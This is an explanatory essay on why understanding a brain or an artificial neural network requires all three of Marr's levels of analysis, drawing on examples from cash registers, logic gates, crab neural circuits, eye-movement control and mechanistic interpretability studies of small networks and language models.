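# Why understanding a brain or neural network takes all three of Marr's levels of analysis

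## Marr's three levels and the claim that none can be left out

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of question about a system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer program or a cash register. At the computational level, a researcher asks what function the system computes and why that function suits its task and surroundings. At the algorithmic level, the researcher asks how the system represents information and what steps it takes to get from input to output. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the scheme in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). He thought nobody could completely understand such a system without answers at all three levels.

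Neuroscientists and psychologists have used the scheme ever since, and some researchers who study artificial neural networks now use it too. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so the people who build a network can read every number in it and still not know how it works. Several groups now argue that an account of a brain or network at only one or two of Marr's levels is incomplete. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "incomplete" means.

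### The hope that neurons would be enough

Marr developed his three levels after being disappointed by research on single nerve cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists were recording from these cells, and the results looked like explanations. Horace Barlow reported in 1953 that one type of cell in the frog's retina fires most strongly in response to a small dark disc moved back and forth, the same stimulus that makes an intact frog turn, jump and snap. The cells seemed to be bug detectors. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and Charles Gross and his colleagues found cells deeper in the visual pathway that respond to hands. In 1972 Barlow proposed as a "dogma" that a description of the signals single cells send, and of how other cells respond to them, is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

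Marr had believed something similar. His own theory of the cerebellum, published in 1969, treated that part of the brain as a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He later still thought the theory might be correct, but it was no use to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory, but didn't explain why or what to put in it. He had the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build it from the cells that feed it. By Marr's test, people who really knew those answers could program them on a computer.

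So Marr moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to try. He first learned there that vision is hard. The edges that matter for three-dimensional shape often do not show up as changes in brightness at all, and any textured surface produces many edge fragments that do not matter. Physiologists had talked of edge detectors as if edges were easy to find in the image.

Marr developed the levels with Tomaso Poggio, and at first there were four. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) separated the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) illustrates the idea with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics of the transform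 is the same however one computes it, but the algorithm depends on the hardware. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, the Fast Fourier Transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical one. By 1982 Marr had dropped the separate level for mechanisms such as adders and had added representation to the level of the algorithm.

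*The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012) traces the scheme to Poggio's work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly, where the levels were cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, which was a real change because a record of behaviour is only a description. He objected to both the psychology of perception and neurophysiology on the same grounds, that they described what subjects or cells do without explaining it. Poggio also considers any complete list of levels arbitrary, and other critics doubt that brains divide into three levels at all, so it is safer to rely on the difference between the questions the levels address than on the number of levels.

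### The cash register

Marr's main illustration was a supermarket cash register. The computational account covers both what the register does and why. It adds, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. To explain why it should add rather than, say, multiply, Marr looked at shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item alone (zero). The total does not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier (commutativity), or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately (associativity). An item bought and then returned for a refund costs nothing overall (inverses). Marr took these four properties to define addition.

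Marr's four rules for the cash register do not quite define addition. An operation that cubes two prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root also obeys all four, yet it would charge about 1.26 for two items priced at 1. For prices in whole pence, a fifth rule closes the gap: any number of items at a penny each costs that number of pence. Marr's example still works with this correction, which also shows that we can check a computational account, and find a gap in it, without opening the machine.

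At the algorithmic level, the first choice is a representation. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and hides others. A power of ten is obvious in decimal and a power of two in binary, while multiplication is laborious in Roman numerals. The next choice is a procedure that suits the notation. To add 89 and 12 in decimal, one starts at the right, where 9 and 2 make 11, writes 1 and carries 1. Then 8, 1 and the carried 1 make 10, so the answer is 101.

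The implementation is whatever physically carries out the steps. It may be gears, silicon, or a child with a pencil who follows the same steps as the register. Marr's favourite example was a machine that two programmers had built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, and that played unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another, though loosely. A conventional computer has about as many connections as gates, whereas a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, and that difference favours parallel algorithms in the brain. Marr held that understanding a whole system takes all three levels, but he allowed that some phenomena within it need only one or two. The afterimage of a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism, as is the fact that three primary colours can match any other, since people have three types of colour receptor.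 The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be some neural circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the drawing has two equally good three-dimensional interpretations.

Marr's three levels are different inquiries into the same thing. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against confusing these levels of analysis with levels of organisation, which run from wholes, such as the brain, down to parts, such as molecules. We can ask what a single gear computes and why, and an implementation-level answer can name an entire brain region. Marr asked the "why" question about individual cells. A neuron in the retina responds to a small patch of the scene, its receptive field, which is circular and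 has an excitatory region and an inhibitory one. The wiring explains how the cell comes to behave this way, but explaining why the field should have that shape requires some theory of how to filter an image.

In his best-known comparison, Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons "is like trying to understand bird flight ...". We have to understand aerodynamics before the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense. Aerodynamics is not larger or smaller than a feather, which is another reason not to treat the levels as different scales of magnification. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers and that birds can fly without flapping. Barlow had made much the same point as Marr in 1961, when he remarked that a wing would mystify anyone who did not know that birds fly.

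Marr (1982) answered the dogma in the closing dialogue of *Vision*. He agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but he denied that anyone could understand stereo vision, the recovery of depth from two eyes, by thinking about neurons. The brain has to match each point in the left eye's image with a point in the right eye's. Two facts about the world make this problem solvable: a mark on a surface is in only one place at a time, and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere because matter holds together. Recording from a cell would not reveal those facts to someone who was not already looking for them.

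### The same questions about a trained network

Researchers have applied Marr's levels to language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), the computational level is the function that shapes the system, the algorithmic level is the set of solutions it seems to find, and the implementation level is how weights and units realise those solutions. The weights and units count as the implementation even though they are themselves numbers in a program, and the chips that run the program are a step further down.

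Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that some earlier writers applied Marr's levels to the process of training, so that "the algorithm" meant the learning algorithm. That leaves open what the trained network does. Without a way to interpret the trained network, we can say only that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns input into output. This is true but doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability provides a way to interpret the network; it tries to explain the network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations. Four of its methods recur below.

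- **Probing**: the researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity.
- **Sparse autoencoders**: the researcher trains a second network to re-express that activity as a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each stands for one recognisable thing.
- **Ablation**: the researcher removes a component, often by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measures what happens to the output.
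- **Activation patching**: the researcher replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and sees whether the output changes to match.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, place probes and sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, because these methods are used to study how the network represents information. They place ablation and the swapping of activity at the implementation level, where the question is which parts matter. The border between the levels is not sharp, and researchers combine methods because a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the network uses it. In amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, researchers delete the direction in the activity that the probe relied on and check whether performance suffers. *Mechanistic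 Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes a different weakness in sparse autoencoders, whose features may not include the concept a researcher cares about.

None of the four methods is designed for the computational level. A researcher who probes, ablates or patches has already chosen a property or behaviour to explain. Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice at the start, but someone still has to decide what the features mean and then, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, test by intervention whether they have any effect. He et al. (2024) judged that most interpretability research had focused on implementation, that some was beginning to reach the algorithmic level, and that the computational level, "perhaps primary", remained relatively unexplored.

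### Three meanings of "incomplete"

He and colleagues argue that research at only one or two levels gives an incomplete understanding, and that each level contributes something the other two do not. They accept studies that don't cover all three, but ask researchers to be clear about which level they are working at. For a model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects, "It can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match" is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation. Any of the three could be true while the others were false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Marr's requirement of all three levels and applies it to language models.

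The claim that no level can be left out predates its use for neural networks. He and colleagues take the argument that an explanation missing a level is incomplete from Krakauer and colleagues, who were writing about brains, and the warning about misidentifying a system's task from Bechtel and Shagrir. Both sources give the implementation level less support than the others, so the case that it is indispensable needs support from elsewhere. Krakauer and colleagues argue against the belief that a neuroscientist who can switch a behaviour on and off by manipulating neurons understands it. They cite an experiment in which neuroscientists' methods failed to explain a simple microprocessor. They defend the upper levels, using the analogy of chess, which a person can understand without knowing what the pieces are made of. Bechtel and Shagrir say they will not dwell on implementation because hardly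 anyone disputes its relevance, and they give it a few sentences at the end.

"Incomplete" can also mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

In its weakest sense, the claim that no level can be left out means that a missing level **leaves a question unanswered**. Bechtel and Shagrir take this view because they think accounts at the three levels answer different but related questions. This would be false if the facts at one level settled the answers at the others, because a further account would then be only a convenience.

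A stronger claim is that a missing level makes the answers at other levels wrong. Suppose an investigator tries a cash register on a single sale of two items at 2 each, sees a total of 4, and concludes that the machine multiplies rather than adds. She may then trace every gear correctly and still mislabel each one as part of a multiplier. This claim can be tested by looking for cases where researchers misdescribed the task and therefore got the mechanism wrong.

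A third reading is that leaving out a level makes the answers at the other levels hard to find. Krakauer and colleagues take Marr's main intuition to be that the algorithm is much harder to work out from the neural hardware than from the problem the system is solving. This reading concerns the order and difficulty of research, and it could be false even if the other two readings are true. It might also be true of brains but false of artificial networks, where an experimenter can record and alter every unit. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends the opposite order even for brains, starting with the hardware and then asking what functions it could serve.

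A researcher can leave out the computational level by never asking what a mechanism is for, or by assuming an answer without testing it. The second is much more common and probably harder to notice. Bechtel and Shagrir warn that an intuitive understanding of the task may be wrong, and that if it is, the explanations built on it are wrong too. They want experiments at the computational level as much as at the others, and think Marr was too optimistic in supposing that the relevant facts about the environment would always be apparent.

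The computational question about a neural network remains open even though its builders chose the training objective, the quantity that training optimised, and can write it down. The question is especially easy to overlook in networks because the known objective seems to answer it. He et al. accept that the objective is known, but observe that a large network's abilities go well beyond any description of it as predicting the next word. They compare the objective with that of evolution, whose only "objective" for a brain is more offspring. A biologist who knows this still has to find out what any particular behaviour is for.

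## Why the facts at one level do not settle the others

An answer at one of Marr's levels does not settle the answers at the other two, because it can be compatible with several answers at each. The same hardware can compute different functions, different algorithms can compute the same function, and different hardware can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call the last two facts multiple realisability, and they use the term underdetermination when the facts at one level fit several accounts at another. Small examples are enough to prove these points, but it is harder to say how much they prove about brains and large networks.

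### One device, two functions

The philosopher Mark Sprevak used an electronic component with two inputs and one output to ask what determines which logical function a component computes, and Dewhurst (2016) describes the case in full in *Individuation Without Representation*. Each input and output is at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 if at least one of them is. The component therefore computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, but OR if 0 volts stands for 1.

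| Input A | Input B | Output | With 5 V as 1 (AND) | With 0 V as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but this is a convention, and the voltages fit the opposite reading equally well. Someone who knows everything about the component's physical behavior therefore still doesn't know which function it computes.

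Dewhurst thinks this is more or less a trick with labels. He agrees that the voltages don't determine the component's logical function. But they do distinguish the component from its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0, and he thinks that is enough to identify the computation. On his view, AND and OR are interpretations we add afterwards.

The same gate can be read as computing either AND or OR, even without swapping the labels 0 and 1. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), describes a gate that works with three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If only low counts as 0, and medium and high both count as 1, it computes OR. Low is 0 and high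 is 1 in both readings, which differ only in how they classify medium.

Shagrir then adds a second gate, whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. On the first grouping it computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. On the second it computes OR. When both gates receive the same two inputs, the pair adds two binary digits on the first grouping. The XOR gate supplies the last digit of the sum and the AND gate supplies the carry, so 1 plus 1 gives 10, binary for two. On the second grouping the pair is two OR gates and doesn't add. So the circuitry alone does not establish even that a device adds, which is the first half of Marr's account of the cash register.

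Shagrir's argument requires only that a system can implement several functions at once, and that scientists may classify it by different functions in different settings. He doesn't claim that every object computes everything. He thinks many physical systems implement only one function of a given complexity, and that three-voltage gates would be an expensive way to build a computer. But a sensor might use one function for a visual task and, after somebody moves it to a different device, use another for a hearing task. The voltages are the same in both settings, so they can't determine which function is relevant. Shagrir concludes that this depends at least partly on content, meaning what the voltages represent.

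Dewhurst can resist by insisting that the full pattern of voltages is the computation. A two-voltage adder and a three-voltage adder would then perform different computations, although both add. Dewhurst accepts this, and he concedes that, taken to its extreme, his view might make no two physical systems computationally equivalent. He calls this a serious issue and is unsure how to answer it. He would still let us say that the two adders share an algorithm, so part of the disagreement is over the word "computation". Marr's levels require some such notion of sameness whatever we call it, because the point of the cash register example was that gears, silicon and a child with a pencil can all do the same sum.

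Shagrir and the philosopher Frances Egan disagree about what determines which function a system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a gate connected to two touch sensors on the left and right of an arm's grasping surface. The gate gives a high voltage if either input is high. If high voltages stand for contact, the arm moves when something touches either side, and we would explain its movement by saying that the gate computes OR. If low voltages stand for contact instead, the arm moves only when something touches both sides, and we would say that the gate computes AND. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts determine it, specifically which voltages the gate receives and how it responds to them, and that talk of representation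 is a gloss on those facts.

Neither of them thinks we could tell which explanation to give by inspecting the gate alone. This agreement is enough to support the claim about Marr's levels. The right explanation depends partly on what the gate is connected to, which is where Marr told researchers to look when asking what a function is for.

### One behaviour, many procedures

Inferring the algorithm from behaviour runs into a similar problem. In the 1970s psychologists were arguing about what happens when people picture something in their minds. Some held that the mind stores something like a picture, a spatial array of points, while others held that it stores propositions, abstract statements such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavioural experiments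 could not decide between them. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

Anderson's proof is short. Suppose a theory has three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus s into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns that representation into another, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response. The response to s is then D(T(E(s))). A rival theory uses different representations, and a translation f takes each of the old representations to a new one without ever merging two of them, so that a reverse translation f⁻¹ also exists. Give the rival these processes, where the operation on the right comes first:

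E\* = f ∘ E  T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹  D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

The rival theory's response to s is D\*(T\*(E\*(s))), which expands to (D ∘ f⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ E)(s). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, leaving D(T(E(s))), the original theory's response. The same cancellation works for any number of intermediate steps. The proof requires that f preserve every distinction the original theory makes between representations, and that a machine could compute both f and its inverse.

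Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and have to say whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer the further the letter is from upright. A picture theory easily explains this. The mind turns an array of points in small steps until it is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. But in a propositional theory, the mind can list the letter's lines, lengths and angles and change the number for its orientation in equally small steps, so this theory also predicts longer times for larger tilts. Anderson thought it no more arbitrary to suppose that the number changes slowly than to suppose that the picture turns slowly.

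He still saw some hope for theorising, because many models fail to fit the data and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents. He thought parsimony and efficiency might help too, although he noticed that they conflicted. A single propositional code is the simplest hypothesis, but a well-designed system tends to have special formats for the kinds of information it handles often. Programmers had added arrays and strings to LISP, which originally had only lists, for that reason.

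Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies he charged Anderson with was assuming that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. This seems to me the right assumption to challenge, because the algebra is correct but applies only to pairs of theories for which a suitable f exists. If one theory's representations discard details that the other theory keeps, the proof does not guarantee that the first can imitate the second, and an experiment that depends on those details might tell them apart.

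Timing can also provide evidence about which algorithm a system runs. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main kind available for choosing between programs with the same behaviour. Two programs may give the same answers but slow down on different problems. Anderson had already allowed for this by having his rival program go through the same number of steps as the original and run each step fast enough to absorb the extra work of translating. But he admitted that adequate knowledge of physiology might rule out such speeds. Timing therefore narrows the choice of algorithm only if we also know something about the implementation level, namely roughly what the hardware can do in a single step.

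Neural data can narrow the choice of algorithm more directly. Anderson granted that a grid of activity on the brain's surface, matching the picture a person was imagining, would be good evidence for the picture theory, but he thought such a discovery unlikely. The evidence of his day, mostly differences between the left and right hemispheres, fitted either theory, since propositions about visual matters could be stored in the right hemisphere. Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* describes the standard that many philosophers now apply, which is that the parts of a good model should correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies in the model to causal relations among those parts. Recordings from owls and gerbils have helped in this way to separate rival accounts of how animals locate sounds. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the algorithm, but behaviour and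 neural evidence together may do so, or at least leave fewer possibilities open.

### One rhythm from many circuits

We can know what a circuit does and which cells form it, and still not know much about the properties of those cells. The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters, controls the muscles of the stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Neuroscientists often assumed that an animal must keep the properties of its cells and synapses close to particular values for such a circuit to work.

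Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used simulation to test whether a circuit needs specific cell properties and synapse strengths to produce a given rhythm. They ran more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of these settings. Several hundred thousand versions, roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm like the one in real animals. Some had nearly indistinguishable activity despite very different settings. Prinz and colleagues suggested that the cell properties and synapse strengths of healthy animals of one species might also differ considerably.

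The other 98 per cent of combinations did not give the right rhythm, so the hardware matters, and a researcher who knew only the rhythm could rule out most of the 20 million. But she could not work back from the rhythm to the settings of a particular animal. She could not safely average the settings of several animals either, because a circuit with average settings may not work.

All the versions have the same three cells, and are probably best thought of as many implementations of one procedure. More recent simulations have used this variety to study what the working circuits have in common. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* starts from 100 models with different settings and similar output, so that the results do not depend on one arbitrary choice, and tests how well each withstands further changes. The rhythm survives changes to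 the synapses better than changes to the electrical properties of the cells. Nobody could have established this as a general fact by measuring one circuit, however well they did it.

### Rival explanations of a fully known network

In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every weight and record every unit, so missing data need not cause ambiguity, as it might in neuroscience. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this access is enough to give a unique explanation. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. They call a mechanistic explanation identifiable if it is the only explanation of a behaviour that meets the criteria researchers use.

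The study used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it had learned to compute XOR. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods always give the same answer but produce different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which one the network follows.

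One of two approaches in mechanistic interpretability is to look first for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that is responsible for the behaviour, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues required the circuit to reproduce the network's answers without error after they removed everything else, and they required a consistent interpretation of its units as logic gates. An interpretation is consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result into 0s and 1s gives the same answer as translating first and then applying the logic gates.

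Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for the places in the network that carry out its steps. They test the match by intervening on both. They set an intermediate value in the algorithm to the value it would have on some other input, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree. The algorithm gets a perfect score if the outputs agree every time.

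With the first method, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. With the second method, the researchers tried only two algorithms, and both passed with a perfect score. They found 159 ways of placing these algorithms in the network. All of these explanations are for one network with a few units, computing a function whose truth table has four rows.

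When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no significant further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

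Some of these totals overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals if they put the same algorithm in different units, and many of the circuits must overlap. Not all of those differences would matter to a researcher who only wanted to know the algorithm. But the search for interpretations also missed some explanations, because it assigned each logic gate to a single unit and left out gates spread over several. I would put less weight on the total of 45,543 than on the finding that two different algorithms passed the same strict test in the same network.

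XOR is also much simpler than what a language model computes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger networks should show why it would. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They suggest that stricter criteria might, such as those of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They also consider accepting the ambiguity. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

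If one network can have several valid explanations, we need a way to tell when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can then test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour, then compare internal activity. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network.

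They first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, but their internal activity differed by algorithm and was more similar between related algorithms. On a scale where 1 means that two networks are indistinguishable by this method, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. This complements Anderson's proof by showing that networks that behave almost identically can follow different procedures, and that examining their internal activity can sometimes reveal the difference.

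Sun and Toneva also tested language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The new measure's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuits reported in those studies. If a model has several valid circuits, as the small XOR networks do, the choice of circuit could affect the result. They also found that they could not define equivalence sensibly without first choosing a level of abstraction, so their measure is useful for showing that two networks share a procedure at a given level, but the researcher must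 choose that level.

### What complete physical knowledge would settle

A reductionist can accept all these examples without giving up reductionism. Bechtel and Shagrir attribute to two philosophers of neuroscience, John Bickle and Valerie Hardcastle, the implicit view that an explanation needs only the details of the neural implementation. A defender of that view could point out that most of the examples leave out relevant facts. The AND/OR device is ambiguous because the description omits what it is connected to. Anderson's theorem covers only stimuli and responses. Each simulated crab circuit has definite settings, and those settings determine its rhythm. The reductionist would say that complete physical knowledge of a system and its surroundings leaves no question open.

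This is right about most of the examples. Egan argues this way in her reply on the touch sensors, since she thinks causal facts about the gate and its inputs decide whether it computes AND or OR. Even Shagrir, who thinks content decides, allows that content itself may reduce to physical facts. He doubts anyone has managed the reduction, but treats it as a separate issue.

The objection fits the XOR network less well. The researchers knew every weight, chose the training data and searched all the circuits, yet two algorithms still passed their test. Perhaps a stricter test would reject one of them. Or perhaps both are true descriptions of the same activity, and there is no further fact about which one the network "really" follows. Either way, more measurements of the network would not have helped. The researchers needed a better account of what it takes for a network to follow an algorithm.

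But even if the reductionist is right that the physical facts fix everything, it does not follow that they explain everything. It is very plausible that the physical facts fix a cash register's function, meaning that any physically identical machine in the same physical surroundings would also add. Yet addition would not appear in a list of the positions of every gear and every coin in the shop. Nor would the list explain why a register with no gears reaches the same total, or why adding is the right thing to do with prices.

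The same gap appears in research on the pyloric circuit. A complete set of equations for one animal's circuit would predict that animal's rhythm, but a researcher would have to start again for the next animal, whose circuit has different settings. After several hundred thousand simulations, she would have as many separate predictions and no explanation of why such different circuits behave alike. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that scientists avoid this problem by finding design principles, which are patterns of organisation that give the same result in different materials. Their example comes from gene control in cells. When two components inhibit each other, they can work as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal falls well below that level. John Tyson and his collaborators showed in computational models that this happens over a broad range of settings.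 The explanation applies to any pair of components that inhibit each other in the right way, whatever they are made of.

The reductionist can reply that mutual inhibition is a physical arrangement too, and so is the connection between a gate and a touch sensor. I think we should agree that the answers at all three levels may be physical facts. But the complete physical record does not show which facts to pick out. Someone who picks mutual inhibition out of the molecular detail because the different cases share it is already answering a question about organisation. The link between a voltage and a touch shows what the gate is for, and anyone who picks it out for that reason is answering a computational question.

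The weakest reading of the claim therefore holds, as long as we take it as a claim about explanation. An account at one level leaves questions unanswered, even if the physical facts about the system and its surroundings fix the answers. These examples don't support the stronger claim that the upper levels contain facts beyond the physical ones. They also don't show that leaving out a level leads researchers to wrong answers at the others, because a many-to-many mapping only makes such mistakes possible.

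## What knowing the task adds to the study of brains

A neuroscientist can record a cell's activity accurately and still misinterpret it if she is wrong about what the animal is doing. Marr's computational level addresses this problem because it covers both what a system computes and why. The why is easy to neglect, and several well-known readings of Marr leave it out.

### The two halves of the computational level

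Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, discuss three of these readings. On the most common one, the computational level merely names the task, such as getting from patterns of light to the edges of objects, and the explanation comes from the other two levels. They reply that this would make the level trivial, since physiologists knew before Marr that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines. Egan identifies the level with the mathematical function the system computes. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the level as a rough sketch of the mechanism, which later research fills in.

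Shagrir and Bechtel agree with Egan that the "what" should be a precise function. But the "why" comes from facts about the mechanism's surroundings that make one function suitable for the task and others useless, so describing the mechanism in more detail will not supply it.

In Marr's example of stereo vision, each eye sees four marks, so there are 16 possible pairings, of which only 4 are correct. The images alone don't rule out the other 12, but the visual system can reject them by relying on the two facts Marr cited against Barlow, that a mark is in only one place at a time and that depth mostly varies smoothly. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where depth jumps almost everywhere. The same neurons could run the same algorithm there and fail to match the right marks. Explaining why they succeed in our world therefore requires mentioning the surfaces of objects as well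 as the neurons.

Marr's theory of edge detection combines a function with a fact about the world in the same way. He proposed that early vision blurs the image slightly, takes the second derivative of brightness, and finds where the result crosses zero. Suppose the brightness at six neighbouring points, after blurring, is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the changes in those steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. These changes go from positive to negative in the middle, where brightness rises fastest.

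This calculation finds sharp changes in brightness, but Marr thought we had "no right to call these edges" without a further reason. We can call them edges because reflected light often changes sharply at the boundary of an object. The system could factorise the brightness values instead, but that would not help it find objects.

The same reason also predicts mistakes. The border of a shadow produces a sharp change in brightness, so the calculation will mark it even though no object ends there. Shagrir and Bechtel accept this, because they think a computational account only has to show that the function works as well as it does because of some real relation in the world, not that it is optimal. Marr wanted to know which function the brain actually computes. Bechtel and Shagrir contrast this with Bayesian models of the mind, which describe what an ideal reasoner would compute, on the assumption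 that people come close to it.

### The eye-movement integrator

The same two philosophers use a brain circuit called the neural integrator to show that Marr's method also works outside vision. The circuit converts signals about how fast the eyes should move into signals about where they should be. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the part that controls horizontal movements seems to lie in two small regions of the brainstem. Researchers think it handles the reflex that steadies the gaze when the head turns, quick jumps from one target to another, and smooth tracking of a moving object.

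Suppose your head turns right at 20 degrees a second for 0.1 seconds. To keep the scene still on your retinas, your eyes have to turn left at the same speed. The velocity signal goes directly to the motor neurons, which turn the eyes, but it stops when the head stops. The eyes then need a lasting signal to hold them in their new position. The integrator provides it by computing

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

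where E is eye position and v is eye velocity, with leftward movement counted as positive. Because the velocity is constant, the integral is 20 × 0.1, or 2 degrees. If the eyes started 3 degrees to the left, they end up 5 degrees to the left. Once the velocity falls to zero, the integral stops growing but does not shrink, so the output stays at 5 degrees although there is no longer any input.

Integration suits this task because the eye's position is its starting position plus the sum of its movements. The two neural signals are therefore related in the same way as the eye's velocity and position. A circuit that signaled only the highest velocity would fail at this task. An eye travels 2 degrees whether it moves at 20 degrees a second for 0.1 seconds or at 40 degrees a second for 0.05 seconds, but that circuit's output would be twice as large for the faster movement, so it would hold the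 eye in the wrong place after at least one of the two.

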